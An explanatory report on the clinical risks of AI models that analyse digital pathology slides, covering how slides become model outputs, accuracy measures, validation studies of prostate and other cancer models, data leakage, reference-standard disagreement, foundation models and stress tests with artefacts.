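# Clinical risks of AI models that read pathology slides: validation, bias and trust

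## How a tissue slide becomes a model's output and then a diagnosis

Pathology is the branch of medicine that identifies disease in tissue, cells and body fluids, and most cancer treatment starts from a pathologist's diagnosis. For more than a century, pathologists have examined thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides under a microscope. Many now read a whole-slide image instead, a high-resolution digital scan of the glass slide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved a scanning system for primary diagnosis in 2017 (Wang and Odabachian, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, 2026). Software can analyse these scans, and hospitals have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) models that detect cancer, grade it or predict how it will behave.

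A model that reads pathology slides can fail in ways that a pathologist does not. It may miss a tumour because the laboratory changed its stain, or raise so many false alarms that patients undergo needless tests. The pathologist may have no way to check its output. Following one prostate biopsy shows where these errors arise.

### From needle to treatment decision

When a blood test or MRI scan suggests a man may have prostate cancer, a urologist uses a hollow needle to take tissue samples called cores, usually ten or more, each about a millimetre thick and one to two centimetres long. The cores go straight into formalin, which fixes the tissue by stopping decay and firming up the proteins. The laboratory then embeds each core in wax and shaves off slices about four thousandths of a millimetre thick. One core could yield some 200 slices, but the laboratory mounts only a handful on glass slides.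 A very small tumour can lie entirely between the mounted slices, where neither a pathologist nor software can detect it.

The lab then stains the slice with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine stain, which turns cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the age of the chemicals, the time in the bath, the thickness of the slice and how well the formalin fixed the tissue. Slices can also fold or tear, and air bubbles can get under the cover glass. Pathologists learn to disregard most of these variations and flaws, but a model may not. A batch effect is a difference between slides that comes from preparation or scanning rather than disease.

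The scanner photographs the slide as thousands of small images and stitches them together. At 20× magnification, the resulting file is 1 to 2 gigabytes, according to Wang and Odabachian. A scanner can lose focus over part of the tissue or miss a faint fragment, and scanners from different manufacturers reproduce the same pink differently. Hospitals often save space with a compressed format that discards some detail, while developers generally prefer to train models on images that keep all of it. A model used in the clinic may therefore have to process a kind of image that was not in its training data.

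Pathologists cannot see some of these faults. Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues (2026) report in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* that MSIntuit, a tool for bowel cancer slides, includes a check for blurred regions that pathologists could not detect, and that the model did worse without this check. Software for checking scans is also becoming a separate product. In August 2026 the scanner manufacturer Leica Biosystems announced FDA clearance for AI-assisted scan-checking software, as Imaging Technology News reported in *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026).

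The pathologist now reads the slides, often a dozen or more for one man. Cancerous prostate glands lack the outer layer of basal cells that benign glands have, but this layer can be hard to see on H&E. In doubtful cases the pathologist orders immunohistochemistry (IHC), an extra stain for a chosen protein, in this case one found in basal cells. If doubt remains, the pathologist may report atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a finding that is suspicious but not enough to diagnose cancer, and the man may need another biopsy. If there is cancer, the pathologist grades it by how far the glands have lost their normal shape and reports a Grade Group from 1 (least aggressive) to 5 (most aggressive). Pathologists disagree about grades, and they also miss cancers. Matzko and colleagues cite false-negative rates of between 1% and 10% for prostate cancer without AI.

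The report goes to a team meeting (in the United States, a tumour board), where urologists, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists consider it alongside the scan, the blood test and the man's general health. For Grade Group 1 they usually recommend active surveillance, which means regular checks and no immediate treatment. For higher groups they lean more towards surgery or radiotherapy, both of which can cause incontinence and impotence. The report reduces the pathologist's judgement to a few lines of text, and the others at the meeting may not know if an AI output influenced those lines.

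### From slide to score

A model starts from the same image file. The file is too large to process whole, so the software first separates tissue from bare glass and then cuts the tissue into square tiles. A typical tile is 256 pixels wide, about an eighth of a millimetre at 20×, and a biopsy slide can produce a couple of thousand of them. Both steps can introduce errors. If the software discards pale tissue along with the background, the model scores the slide without it. A tile shows individual cells well but cuts off the wider arrangement of the glands, which is much of what a pathologist grades.

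A neural network called an encoder then turns each tile into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that represents the tile. Increasingly, the encoder is a pathology foundation model, a large image model trained on many unlabelled slides and reused by others as the base for specific tasks. One common way to train without labels is to make two altered copies of a tile, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and adjust the network until it gives the copies similar embeddings and different tiles different ones. This training doesn't separate medical differences from other ones. If one hospital's slides are slightly bluer than another's, the embeddings can reflect that colour difference as well as the shape of the nuclei, and any tool built on the encoder can inherit it.

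Those embeddings must be combined into one answer for the slide. Developers rarely have a diagnosis for each tile, because outlining tumours by hand takes experts a long time, but they do have the pathologist's report on the whole slide. Multiple-instance learning therefore treats the slide as a bag of tiles with a single label. A bag labelled "cancer" holds at least one cancerous tile, though nobody knows which, and a bag labelled "benign" holds none. Over many bags, training raises the scores of features found only in the cancer bags. Ideally, those features are signs of cancer, but they could also be the pen marks that pathologists sometimes leave beside a tumour. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

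How to combine the tiles is a real choice. Suppose a slide has 2,000 tiles and a tumour covers four of them. If the model averages the tile scores, four tiles at 0.95 among 1,996 at 0.02 lift the slide's score from 0.020 to 0.022, and the tumour all but vanishes. If the model takes the highest tile score instead, the tumour stands out, but so does any single mistake. Should one benign tile in 10,000 score high by accident, about 18% of benign slides this size will contain at least one. Many current models use attention, a weighted average whose weights come out of training:

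z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Each h is the embedding of a tile and each a is that tile's weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A last, small network turns z into a score for the slide. Attention can put nearly all the weight on the four tiles that matter, but it may give almost none to a rare tumour unlike anything in the training slides. Not every product is trained this way. Ibex, an Israeli company, trained its prostate model on about 1.36 million image patches from 549 slides that experts had annotated by hand.

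The software then compares the slide's score with a decision threshold, the score at or above which the model calls a case positive. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. A threshold that suited the developer's slides can be wrong elsewhere, because another scanner or stain may shift every score up or down, so some makers reset it on site. Matzko and colleagues report that MSIntuit and Ibex's Galen Prostate each calibrate on 30 cases at a new laboratory. That many cases can give only a rough estimate of how well a threshold works. If it catches 29 of 30 known positive slides, the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive slides it would catch overall is about 83% to almost 100%.

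The pathologist sees a label, such as "suspicious" or a Grade Group, and often a heat map that colours the slide by tile score or attention weight. The scores and weights are easy to confuse. A high score means that the model rates the tile as likely cancer, whereas a high weight means only that the tile counted for a lot in the sum, possibly towards "benign".

### Measures of accuracy

Researchers score a model against a reference standard, the diagnosis they count as correct. For prostate slides, that is usually the opinion of one or more pathologists, sometimes aided by immunohistochemistry (IHC), so it includes their errors. The invented counts below are for 1,000 slides, 400 of which show cancer.

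| | Cancer (reference standard) | No cancer (reference standard) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 380 | 60 | 440 |
| Model negative | 20 | 540 | 560 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model classifies as positive, here 380 of 400 (95%). Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it classifies as negative, here 540 of 600 (90%). Predictive value is the chance that an output is right, which is 380 in 440 (86%) for a positive output and 540 in 560 (96%) for a negative one.

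A pathologist looking at an alert needs to know its predictive value, the probability that it is correct, which depends on how common the disease is. If the same model is used in a laboratory where only 100 slides in 1,000 show cancer, it finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. An alert is now right 51% of the time, though the model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The results also depend on whether the researchers counted slides or patients. With 12 slides per man and a specificity of 90% per slide, a man without cancer has only a 28% chance of having no false alerts, if the errors are independent.

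The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random disease-free one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It is convenient because it needs no threshold, but that also limits what it can show. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.2, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a cancer that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.4 and falls below a threshold of 0.5. The MSIntuit validation study, which Matzko and colleagues quote, called the measure "not relevant to clinical practice". That seems too harsh, since the AUROC is a fair way to compare two models on the same slides, but it doesn't show how many cancers a hospital will miss.

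These figures are only as reliable as the checking behind them. To save money, some studies use confirmatory IHC only on slides that the model classified as negative. These studies can't identify the false positives, so they can't estimate specificity.

### Where the output enters the work

The same score carries different risks depending on who sees it and when. In a second read, the pathologist makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI output. If the model misses a cancer, the patient is no worse off than without the model, provided the pathologist read the slide as carefully as they would have alone. The harm comes mostly from false alerts, which take time to dismiss and may prompt an extra stain. In a concurrent read, the pathologist sees the output while making the diagnosis. This can save more time, but it increases the risk of automation bias, in which the pathologist accepts the model's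 wrong advice over their own correct judgement or misses something the model failed to flag.

Other laboratories use the score to prioritise slides. In Wales, the Ibex Galen platform used a traffic-light system to sort slides by likelihood of cancer, so that pathologists could take the most urgent cases first (Welsh Government, 2023). A wrong score delays a diagnosis but does not cause a missed one, as long as pathologists still read every slide and do not assume that low-priority slides are free of cancer.

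Unlike detection, grading begins once the pathologist knows there is cancer. A difference of one grade can decide whether a man has surveillance or surgery. When pathologists disagree on the grade, no routine stain can show who is right, so the practical check is another pathologist's opinion.

Some models use the H&E slide alone to predict molecular markers that ordinarily require a separate laboratory test. MSIntuit does this for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that affects the choice of drugs in bowel cancer. Pathologists cannot reliably see this marker on H&E, so they cannot catch a wrong prediction by re-examining the slide. The laboratory test could catch it, but MSIntuit is a pre-screen meant to reduce testing, so a patient it wrongly rules out may never get that test. Prognostic predictions are also hard to check. ArteraAI Prostate combines the slide with clinical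 data to estimate the risk of distant spread at 5 and 10 years (Sevim, Hajar and Sonawane, 2026), and a single patient's outcome years later can hardly prove a probability wrong.

Reporting slides without a pathologist would remove the last human check. Such proposals usually concern slides that a very sensitive model scores as benign. Safety would then depend on the model's negative predictive value, since nobody would look again at a cancer it had missed. The authorised tissue products that Matzko and colleagues identified all keep a human in the loop. The College of American Pathologists wants it to stay that way, and told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that "pathologists make diagnoses" in a February 2026 statement, according to CAP Today.

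*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends that a laboratory start with a silent phase, in which the tool runs alongside ordinary work, before adopting any of these uses. It also recommends a clear policy for cases where the pathologist and the model disagree.

### Extent of clinical use in late 2026

Most tools now in clinical use assist with narrow tasks: detecting and grading prostate cancer, finding breast cancer and its spread to lymph nodes, or scoring IHC stains. No single tool helps with every element of a breast pathology report, according to *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026*. Matzko and colleagues, whose search ended in February 2026, found four FDA-authorised products that analyse whole-slide images for cancer: three for prostate tissue and one for cervical smears. They found a larger group on the European market.

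Most adoption figures measure slide scanning, not AI use. Lagemann, Christensen and Corbett (2026), in *Digital Pathology 2026*, a report from the US research firm KLAS, estimate that fewer than 15% of US healthcare organisations have chosen a digital pathology supplier. Lagemann told Bristow (2026) that most of those laboratories do only a small part of their tissue work digitally. Bristow's article, *Who's Topping the Digital Charts?*, puts digital adoption above 50% in several European countries, including the UK and Sweden. A laboratory has to scan its slides before it can run AI on them, so routine in-house use of AI in the United States must be below 15%. Pennic (2026), in *KLAS Digital Pathology 2026 Report*, describes US hospitals as mainly still evaluating AI, chiefly for breast and prostate cancer.

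Some places are well ahead of that. Albert (2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota uses more than 20 algorithms across pathology and laboratory medicine, and has built or is developing about ten times as many. In July 2026 the laboratory CorePlus announced that it had brought ArteraAI Prostate into routine use, a first for Puerto Rico (Imaging Technology News, *CorePlus Integrates Prostate Cancer Risk Stratification Tool into Digital Pathology Diagnostic Workflow*, 2026). British hospitals use AI too, and the NHS has tested it on prostate biopsies in the Articulate Pro study (University of Oxford, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, 2026). It is unclear how many British hospitals use it. In *Introducing our theme*, Davies (2026) writes that AI is already used in British tissue diagnosis, and asks members of the Royal College of Pathologists to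 help the College form an up-to-date picture.

The newest systems are the least established in hospitals. Da, Chen and colleagues found in *Computational Pathology in the Era of Emerging Foundation and Agentic AI* (2026) that only a small fraction of pathology foundation models have reached sustained use there. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are a partial exception. Sevim and colleagues write that pathologists widely use them for administration and teaching, though professional advice discourages using them for diagnosis.

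## Accuracy studies on archived slides

Most evidence on pathology AI comes from slides that pathologists reported years ago. Researchers take glass slides from a hospital archive, scan them, run the model on the scans and compare its answers with a reference standard. The patients have already been treated, so a wrong answer harms nobody, and the researchers don't have to wait for new patients.

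In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) tested GleasonAI, a prostate model from the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, on 10,366 biopsy cores from 1,028 men in 14 Swedish regions. The biopsies dated from 1998 to 2015. Grading rules have changed since then, so pathologists regraded the cores by current rules, and one pathologist's grades served as the reference standard. The team had set out its design and analysis plan beforehand in *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. GleasonAI's developers had used none of these slides. External validation means testing a model on slides from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

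GleasonAI flagged 3,983 of the 4,133 cores with cancer, a sensitivity of 96.4%, and cleared 5,752 of the 6,233 benign ones, a specificity of 92.3%. It missed 150 cancerous cores and wrongly flagged 481 benign ones. Of all the cores it flagged, 89% had cancer.

Grading needs a different measure, because a model that says Grade Group 2 when the pathologist says 3 is less wrong than one that says 5. Ji and colleagues used quadratic-weighted kappa:

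κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here O is the share of cores that the pathologist put in grade i and the model in grade j. E is the share expected by chance if the two graded independently but used each grade as often as they actually did. The weight w makes an error of two grades count four times as much as an error of one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

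GleasonAI's kappa was 0.86 when benign cores counted as grade 0, but only about 0.7 on the cancerous cores alone. Benign cores are mostly easy to classify, and including them gives the model credit for telling cancer from no cancer. The lower figure is more relevant for a man with cancer.

### What reviews of these studies have found

McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology: a systematic review and meta-analysis*, searched the literature up to June 2022 and found 100 accuracy studies, covering many diseases and more than 152,000 slides. The 48 studies whose results could be pooled had a mean sensitivity of 96.3% and a mean specificity of 93.3%.

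The review's headline mean sensitivity is five points higher than its subgroup figures imply. Mean sensitivity was 92% for the 48 cancer models and 76% for the two models of other diseases, which together make up the whole pool and average about 91%. The gap is probably due to the pooling method, which averages on a log-odds scale and so gives a result close to the typical study, while a few poor models lower a plain average. Sensitivity also varied by organ, with a mean of 83% for breast models and 95% for models of prostate and kidney cancer.

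The reviewers rated each study with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. It covers how the researchers chose patients, how they ran the test, what they used as the reference standard, and whether timing or exclusions could have distorted the result. Of the 100 studies, 99 had at least one area that was at high or unclear risk of bias or raised doubts about whether the result applied to ordinary practice. Patient selection was the worst area, with 42 of the 48 pooled studies at high or unclear risk. "Unclear" often meant that the researchers hadn't reported the necessary information, so readers can't tell whether the results were wrong.

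Many of the test sets were also small. Among studies that reported the number of slides, the median was 113. If 50 slides in a set that size show cancer and the model detects 48 of them, its sensitivity is 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to over 99%.

In the review, models with external validation had higher sensitivity and specificity (95% and 92%) than models without it (91% and 87%). This is surprising because moving a model to a new hospital doesn't improve it. However, different teams built the two groups of models, and the more careful teams may have been the ones that tested elsewhere. McGenity and colleagues add that the raw counts they could find often came from the internal test only.

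A model can be less accurate on slides from a hospital other than the one where it was developed. *Deep Learning Methodologies Applied to Digital Pathology in Prostate Cancer* (2023) lists a grading model trained on 182 slides. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.71 in internal testing to 0.57 on outside tissue. The outside samples were also of a different type, small discs of tissue from many patients mounted together, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone. The same review lists a model with an F1 of 0.97 from an internal test on only 20 samples, and many of its entries have no external test.

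Ma, Jamdade and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Histopathology Explorer for comprehensive analysis of the evolving AI landscape*, catalogued more than 1,400 deep-learning studies and found that nearly 40% of those from 2015 to 2023 had tested on more than one group of patients, though the figure depends on how such testing is defined. That share had not clearly risen, although the yearly number of papers almost quadrupled between 2019 and 2022. In 46.3% of the papers, the researchers shared neither data nor code, so nobody else could repeat the test.

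In *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, Arun, Grosheva and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter criterion to lung cancer models, counting only validation on slides from a separate source. Only about 10% of 239 papers on lung models described such a validation. Of the 22 studies included in the review, 86% were at high risk of bias in patient selection or study design, and only four reported sensitivity or specificity. Most reported an AUROC, which does not show how a model performs at a given decision threshold.

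Incomplete reporting also limited *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology* (2026). Too few of the included studies gave counts of right and wrong answers to pool accuracy, so the reviewers mainly described the spread of AUROCs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Diagnostic Pathology*, Mishra, Jayant and colleagues (2026) judged the risk of bias less severely, as mostly moderate, but they included only 13 studies.

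Newer reviews sometimes repeat older evidence. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* (2026) cites sensitivity above 96% and specificity above 93%, from more than 150,000 slides. These are very probably the 2024 figures, which are based on papers from 2022 and earlier.

### Public evidence on marketed products

Many commercial products lack the published evidence that a hospital might expect before buying one. In *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, Matthews, McGenity and colleagues (2024) searched for all public evidence on 26 products that analyse H&E slides and were on the European or British market by September 2023. They found a peer-reviewed external validation for 11 products (42%) and no scientific publication of any kind for another 11.

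Only 4 of the 23 publications had no authors or funding from the product's company. Seven of the 15 products with publications reached the market before their first publication appeared. External tests used between about 100 and 13,000 slides, and about two thirds of the studies that described their scanners used only one. Four products had much broader testing, with slides from more than 20 sources.

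For 24 of the 26 products, the law let the manufacturer itself declare that the product met European rules, without outside review of the evidence. Newer European rules put most such software in a higher risk class that requires outside review, with a transition period for products already on sale. Some companies may have good evidence that they have not published, but hospitals can't assess it. The products themselves are also hard to identify. Matzko and colleagues had to use AI-guided web searches and the references in articles to find the European ones.

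### Patients in both training and test data

A model has to be tested on patients whose slides were not in its training data, because a large network can memorise its training images. Matzko and colleagues cite deep-learning models that performed "perfectly" on randomly generated labels, which is possible only by memorising the label of each image.

In pathology this kind of data leakage happens easily, because one patient supplies many images. The prostate study *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Evaluate Performance of a Classifier* (2019) used 333 tissue cores from 231 patients, which the researchers cut into tiles about a fifth of a millimetre wide. If someone shuffled tiles like these and set aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test tile would have neighbours in the training set with the same stain, the same scan and the same patient's glands. The model could then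 score well by recognising the core. Preventing this requires splitting the tiles by patient rather than by core, because some patients supplied more than one core.

Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, kept their test patients properly separate. They had developed their model partly on slides from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, so they tested it there only on patients they had not used for training or tuning. Test patients must be kept out of tuning too, because a developer who tries 50 settings and keeps the one that does best on the test slides has fitted the model to those slides. Other teams report this separation less clearly, and McGenity and colleagues list uncertainty over whether training and test data were mixed among the most common reasons for the poor ratings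 they gave.

Public slide collections can also cause leakage. The best known is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American archive of tumour slides with genetic data, which 19.5% of the studies in Ma and colleagues' catalogue used. A team can split its own slides correctly and still build on a foundation model trained on the same public slides. That model would have been trained without the diagnoses, so this leak is milder than the first, but the test slides are no longer new to it. Reuse also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Two of the 13 studies in Mishra and colleagues' review seem to use the same 791 head and neck slides from 500 TCGA patients.

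### Slides chosen for the test

Researchers working from an archive can choose their slides, and they can raise a model's measured accuracy by testing it only on obvious cancers and obviously benign tissue. Ten of the 22 lung studies that Arun and colleagues reviewed were retrospective case-control studies, in which researchers select people with and without the disease separately. This design makes it easy to leave out difficult slides, though it doesn't require researchers to do so.

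Ji and colleagues' Swedish slides came from two case-control groups chosen for another purpose. Each group matched men who had died of prostate cancer with men who had not, so about half of those with scanned biopsies had died of the disease, far more than in an ordinary clinic. In one group, only 290 of 3,420 men had scanned biopsy material after quality checks. If the missing slides were the faded and torn ones, the model's test was easier than a test on the whole archive would have been.

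Blilie and colleagues instead kept only difficult slides, 510 from laboratories in Norway, France and Switzerland for which the pathologist had ordered IHC to settle the diagnosis. The model's AUROC on these slides ranged from 0.951 to 0.993, depending on the laboratory. GleasonAI, from the same research group, reached 0.980 and 0.990 on the two Swedish groups, which included both easy and hard cores. So the difficult slides lowered the AUROC in at least one laboratory, though it stayed high. I would trust a figure like this more than a higher one from slides of unknown difficulty.

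### Rare disease behind a good average

A single accuracy figure can hide a group of patients for whom the model fails, a problem researchers call hidden stratification. For example, if 980 of 1,000 cancers are common types and 20 are a rare type, a model that finds 98% of the common cancers and none of the rare ones still has a sensitivity of 96%. Bani (2026), in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, lists hidden stratification among the causes of deceptively high accuracy.

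Sometimes the test set contains no cases of the rare type. Arun and colleagues found 16 models that sort lung cancers by type. Thirteen of them only distinguished adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, the two most common types. The other three could also identify small cell carcinoma, which grows fast and needs different treatment. A model limited to two types will misclassify a small cell tumour as one of them, and this error won't show up if the test set contains no such tumours. This may not matter if a pathologist has already ruled out small cell carcinoma, but few of the papers explained where in the diagnostic process the model was meant to be used.

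The remedy is to report results separately for each tumour type and to collect enough rare cases to make those results meaningful. Archives suit this well because researchers can gather 20 years of cases of an unusual tumour. A hospital that tests a tool on one month of its own slides may not see any.

### Disagreement in the reference standard

The reference standard for prostate grade is open to dispute. Ji and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 35,258 patients in which more than half of the laboratories graded significantly differently from the national average. Within 71% of the laboratories, individual pathologists also differed significantly from one another.

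In their own study, such figures depended heavily on the choice of slides. In one group of patients, three pathologists graded 548 cancerous cores on which two of them had already disagreed. Each pathologist's average kappa with the other two was between 0.57 and 0.67, and the model's average with all three was 0.62. In the other group, three pathologists graded 347 randomly chosen cores. The average kappas were 0.90 to 0.94 for the pathologists and 0.90 for the model. The model performed about as well as an expert on both sets, though towards the lower end. Reporting only the second result would hide how much pathologists disagree on some cores.

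Errors in the reference standard can raise or lower a model's score. If the reference pathologist is wrong about 3% of slides, a perfect model will score 97%. If the developers trained the model on the same pathologist's grades, it may repeat that pathologist's errors, and each shared error will count as correct. Using a panel of pathologists reduces the first problem. The 2019 prostate study used six, with 1 to 27 years of experience, although only four graded every core. No routine stain can settle a grade, so a study of this kind can show at most that a model's grades agree with those of experts.

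### Foundation models against task-specific models

Pathology foundation models seemed to offer a way around some of these problems. An encoder trained on slides from many laboratories should handle slides from a new one better, and it needs fewer labelled examples for each task. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Foundation Models – A Panacea for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology?*, using more than 100,000 prostate biopsy cores from 7,342 patients at 15 sites in 11 countries. They compared two foundation models with a task-specific model, which Ji and colleagues later tested under the name GleasonAI. Its developers had trained the whole network for prostate diagnosis, from image tile to grade.

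The foundation models were useful when labelled slides were scarce. With plenty of labelled slides, the task-specific model matched them and in some comparisons did better. The differences were larger on measures other than average performance. Extensive task-specific training markedly reduced clinically significant grading errors and mistakes on unusual-looking tissue, and results varied less from scanner to scanner. The foundation models also used up to 35 times as much energy as the task-specific model.

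Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Swedish slides with two foundation models, UNI and Virchow2. Both usually found more of the cancers than GleasonAI but raised more false alarms. In the larger group of patients, they had higher sensitivity in 13 of 14 regions and lower specificity in most. Differences in the models' thresholds for malignancy could partly explain this pattern, and a laboratory that wanted AI to catch missed cancers might prefer it. A clearer weakness was that the foundation models agreed less with the pathologist the older the slides were, whereas GleasonAI's kappa stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across all slide ages.

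Both comparisons call for caution because the group that built the task-specific model ran them, although it published its protocols in advance. The group also adjusted every part of its own model to the task, but left the UNI and Virchow2 encoders unchanged ("frozen") and trained only the layers that combine their embeddings. Many developers use foundation models this way, so the comparison is realistic, but it does not show how well UNI or Virchow2 would do if fully retrained on prostate slides.

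The result also does not carry over to every organ or task. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) compared 19 foundation models on 9,528 slides of lung, bowel, stomach and breast cancer. CONCH came first and Virchow2 a close second, and a combination of the two beat either one alone in 55% of tasks. The results also suggested that the variety of the training slides matters more than their number. The study included no prostate slides and did not compare the foundation models with models built for a single task.

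### How common the cancer is

Even a sound study can mislead a laboratory that has a different mix of patients. Archive sets tend to have a high proportion of cancer slides. In the Swiss part of Blilie and colleagues' study, for example, 60% of the slides were malignant. The table shows how a model with 97% sensitivity and 90% specificity would perform on 10,000 slides in two laboratories.

| | 60% of slides show cancer | 5% of slides show cancer |
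|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 5,820 of 6,000 | 485 of 500 |
| Benign slides flagged | 400 of 4,000 | 950 of 9,500 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 5,820 in 6,220 (94%) | 485 in 1,435 (34%) |
| Chance that an unflagged slide is benign | 3,600 in 3,780 (95%) | 8,550 in 8,565 (99.8%) |

The general formula for the third row, the positive predictive value, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

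An alert from this model multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.97/0.10, or 9.7, in either laboratory. In the first, the odds rise from 6:4 to about 15:1. In the second, they rise from 1:19 to only about 1:2, so two alerts in three are false. A pathologist there would soon learn to expect false alarms and could dismiss a correct alert.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. A laboratory with few cancers may also see smaller and earlier ones, which are harder to find. Specificity can vary between test sets. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (2024) lists two external tests of one prostate model, with specificities of 99.3% and 93%, or 7 and 70 false alarms per 1,000 benign samples.

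### How many slides a patient has

Most studies measure accuracy per slide or per core, but the chance of at least one false alert rises with the number of slides a patient has. If a tool has a specificity of 96% per slide and its errors are independent, a man without cancer who has nine slides has about a 31% chance (1 − 0.96⁹) of at least one false alert.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. One man's slides share a stain, a scanner and his own tissue, so if inflammation in his prostate causes a false alert on one slide, it will probably cause others. In the extreme case, where the model flags either all nine slides or none, 96% of healthy men have no false alerts and the other 4% have nine each. The average is still 0.36 false alerts per man, as it would be with independent errors, but far fewer men have any.

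In a less extreme and more realistic example, one man in ten has tissue that the model often misclassifies, and it flags 31% of his benign slides. It flags 1% of everyone else's. Specificity per slide is still 96%, but now about 83% of healthy men have no false alert. A laboratory cannot tell from the per-slide figure which of these situations it will face, so researchers have to count by patient, as a hospital does when it uses the tool live.

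A model is more likely to miss a patient's cancer entirely if its errors on his slides are correlated. If three of a man's slides show cancer and the model misses 3% of such slides independently, it will miss all three in about one man in 37,000. If the same cause makes it miss the cancer on all three slides, the figure could be as high as 3 in 100. Readers of a study that reports only sensitivity per slide could badly misjudge the tool's safety if they assume that it will catch on a second slide the cancer it missed on the first.

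### Decisions and patients

No pathologist acted on the model's output in these studies, so the studies cannot show what effect that output would have had. GleasonAI missed 150 cancerous cores in Sweden, but nobody knows how many of those a pathologist using it would have caught, or how many of its 481 false alarms would have led to an extra stain. A pathologist might also have ignored some of its correct alerts.

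Ji and colleagues used the model to grade all the available slides from each of 965 men, then linked the grades to death records. Men whom the model placed in Grade Group 5 had roughly five to seven times the risk of dying of prostate cancer of those in Grade Group 1. This is good evidence that the model's grades reflect real differences in the disease. But the men's doctors had chosen treatment based on the original pathologist's report, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have lived longer if the doctors had used the model's grade instead.

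The model also classified 58 of the 965 men as benign, although all 965 had prostate cancer, and 18 of the 58 later died of it. Some may have had no visible tumour on the slides that survived. For the others, the harm would have depended on whether a pathologist also read the slides and how that pathologist responded to the "benign" result. Only a prospective study can measure that, and Arun and colleagues found no completed prospective cohort studies or randomised trials among the external validations of lung cancer models.

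## Stress tests with damaged, altered and unfamiliar slides

When a model does worse at a second hospital, a study of archived slides rarely shows why, because the scanner, the stain and the patients all differ. A stress test changes one thing and keeps the tissue the same. For example, researchers blur a slide, add a thread or rescan it on another machine. Any change in the model's answer must then come from that alteration.

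### Blur, dirt and colour

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, tested a prostate cancer detector that had been more than 98% accurate on outside slides. From each of six sets of scans, they took 120,000 tiles that the model had classified correctly, so its F1 score started at 1. They then digitally added common artefacts, which are flaws from slide preparation or scanning.

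| Alteration | F1 score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Tile flipped | above 0.98 |
| Tile rotated | above 0.976 |
| Oil drop from a fingerprint | below 0.98 |
| Tissue distorted, as in cutting | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| JPEG quality cut from 80% to 15% | above 0.95 |
| Thread lying across the tissue | as low as 0.92 |

A flipped tile contains the same tissue, so the small loss from flipping shows how easily any change to the image can alter the model's answer on a borderline tile. The test used only tiles that the model had initially classified correctly, so every changed answer counted as a loss. An oil drop seems to cause little more loss than flipping, but a thread clearly causes more.

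Blur was more worrying. A blur three pixels wide, which pathologists would still accept, made the model miss 2,476 of 50,000 tumour tiles (5%), and stronger blur did steadily more harm. Blur mainly causes misses, which give the pathologist no warning, whereas a false alarm prompts a second look. A man's large tumour would probably still be found, since the model would flag most of its tiles. But after a stronger blur, the missed tiles tended to contain a single tumour gland or less, or tumour that closely resembles benign tissue. A pathologist could easily overlook these too.

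The team also recoloured the tiles to match nine staining styles, and accuracy fell substantially with the styles that looked poor to the eye. The altered tiles produced up to four times as many false positives in scans where all the benign tiles came from beside a tumour as in scans with more healthy tissue. A stress test that uses only healthy slides will therefore underestimate false positives.

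Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues did not test air bubbles. They also left out folds, which are hard to imitate digitally, and pen marks, because laboratories usually scan diagnostic slides before anyone draws on them. Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues cite other experiments in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (2023) in which artificial folds and marker ink caused errors, and heavier damage caused more.

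### Whether larger models are sturdier

The 2021 detector was a single network trained for one task. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models and two older general-purpose networks with eleven alterations. For each tile, their software searched within a set limit for the version of the alteration that reduced the model's performance most. They averaged the AUROC over limits from mild to severe.

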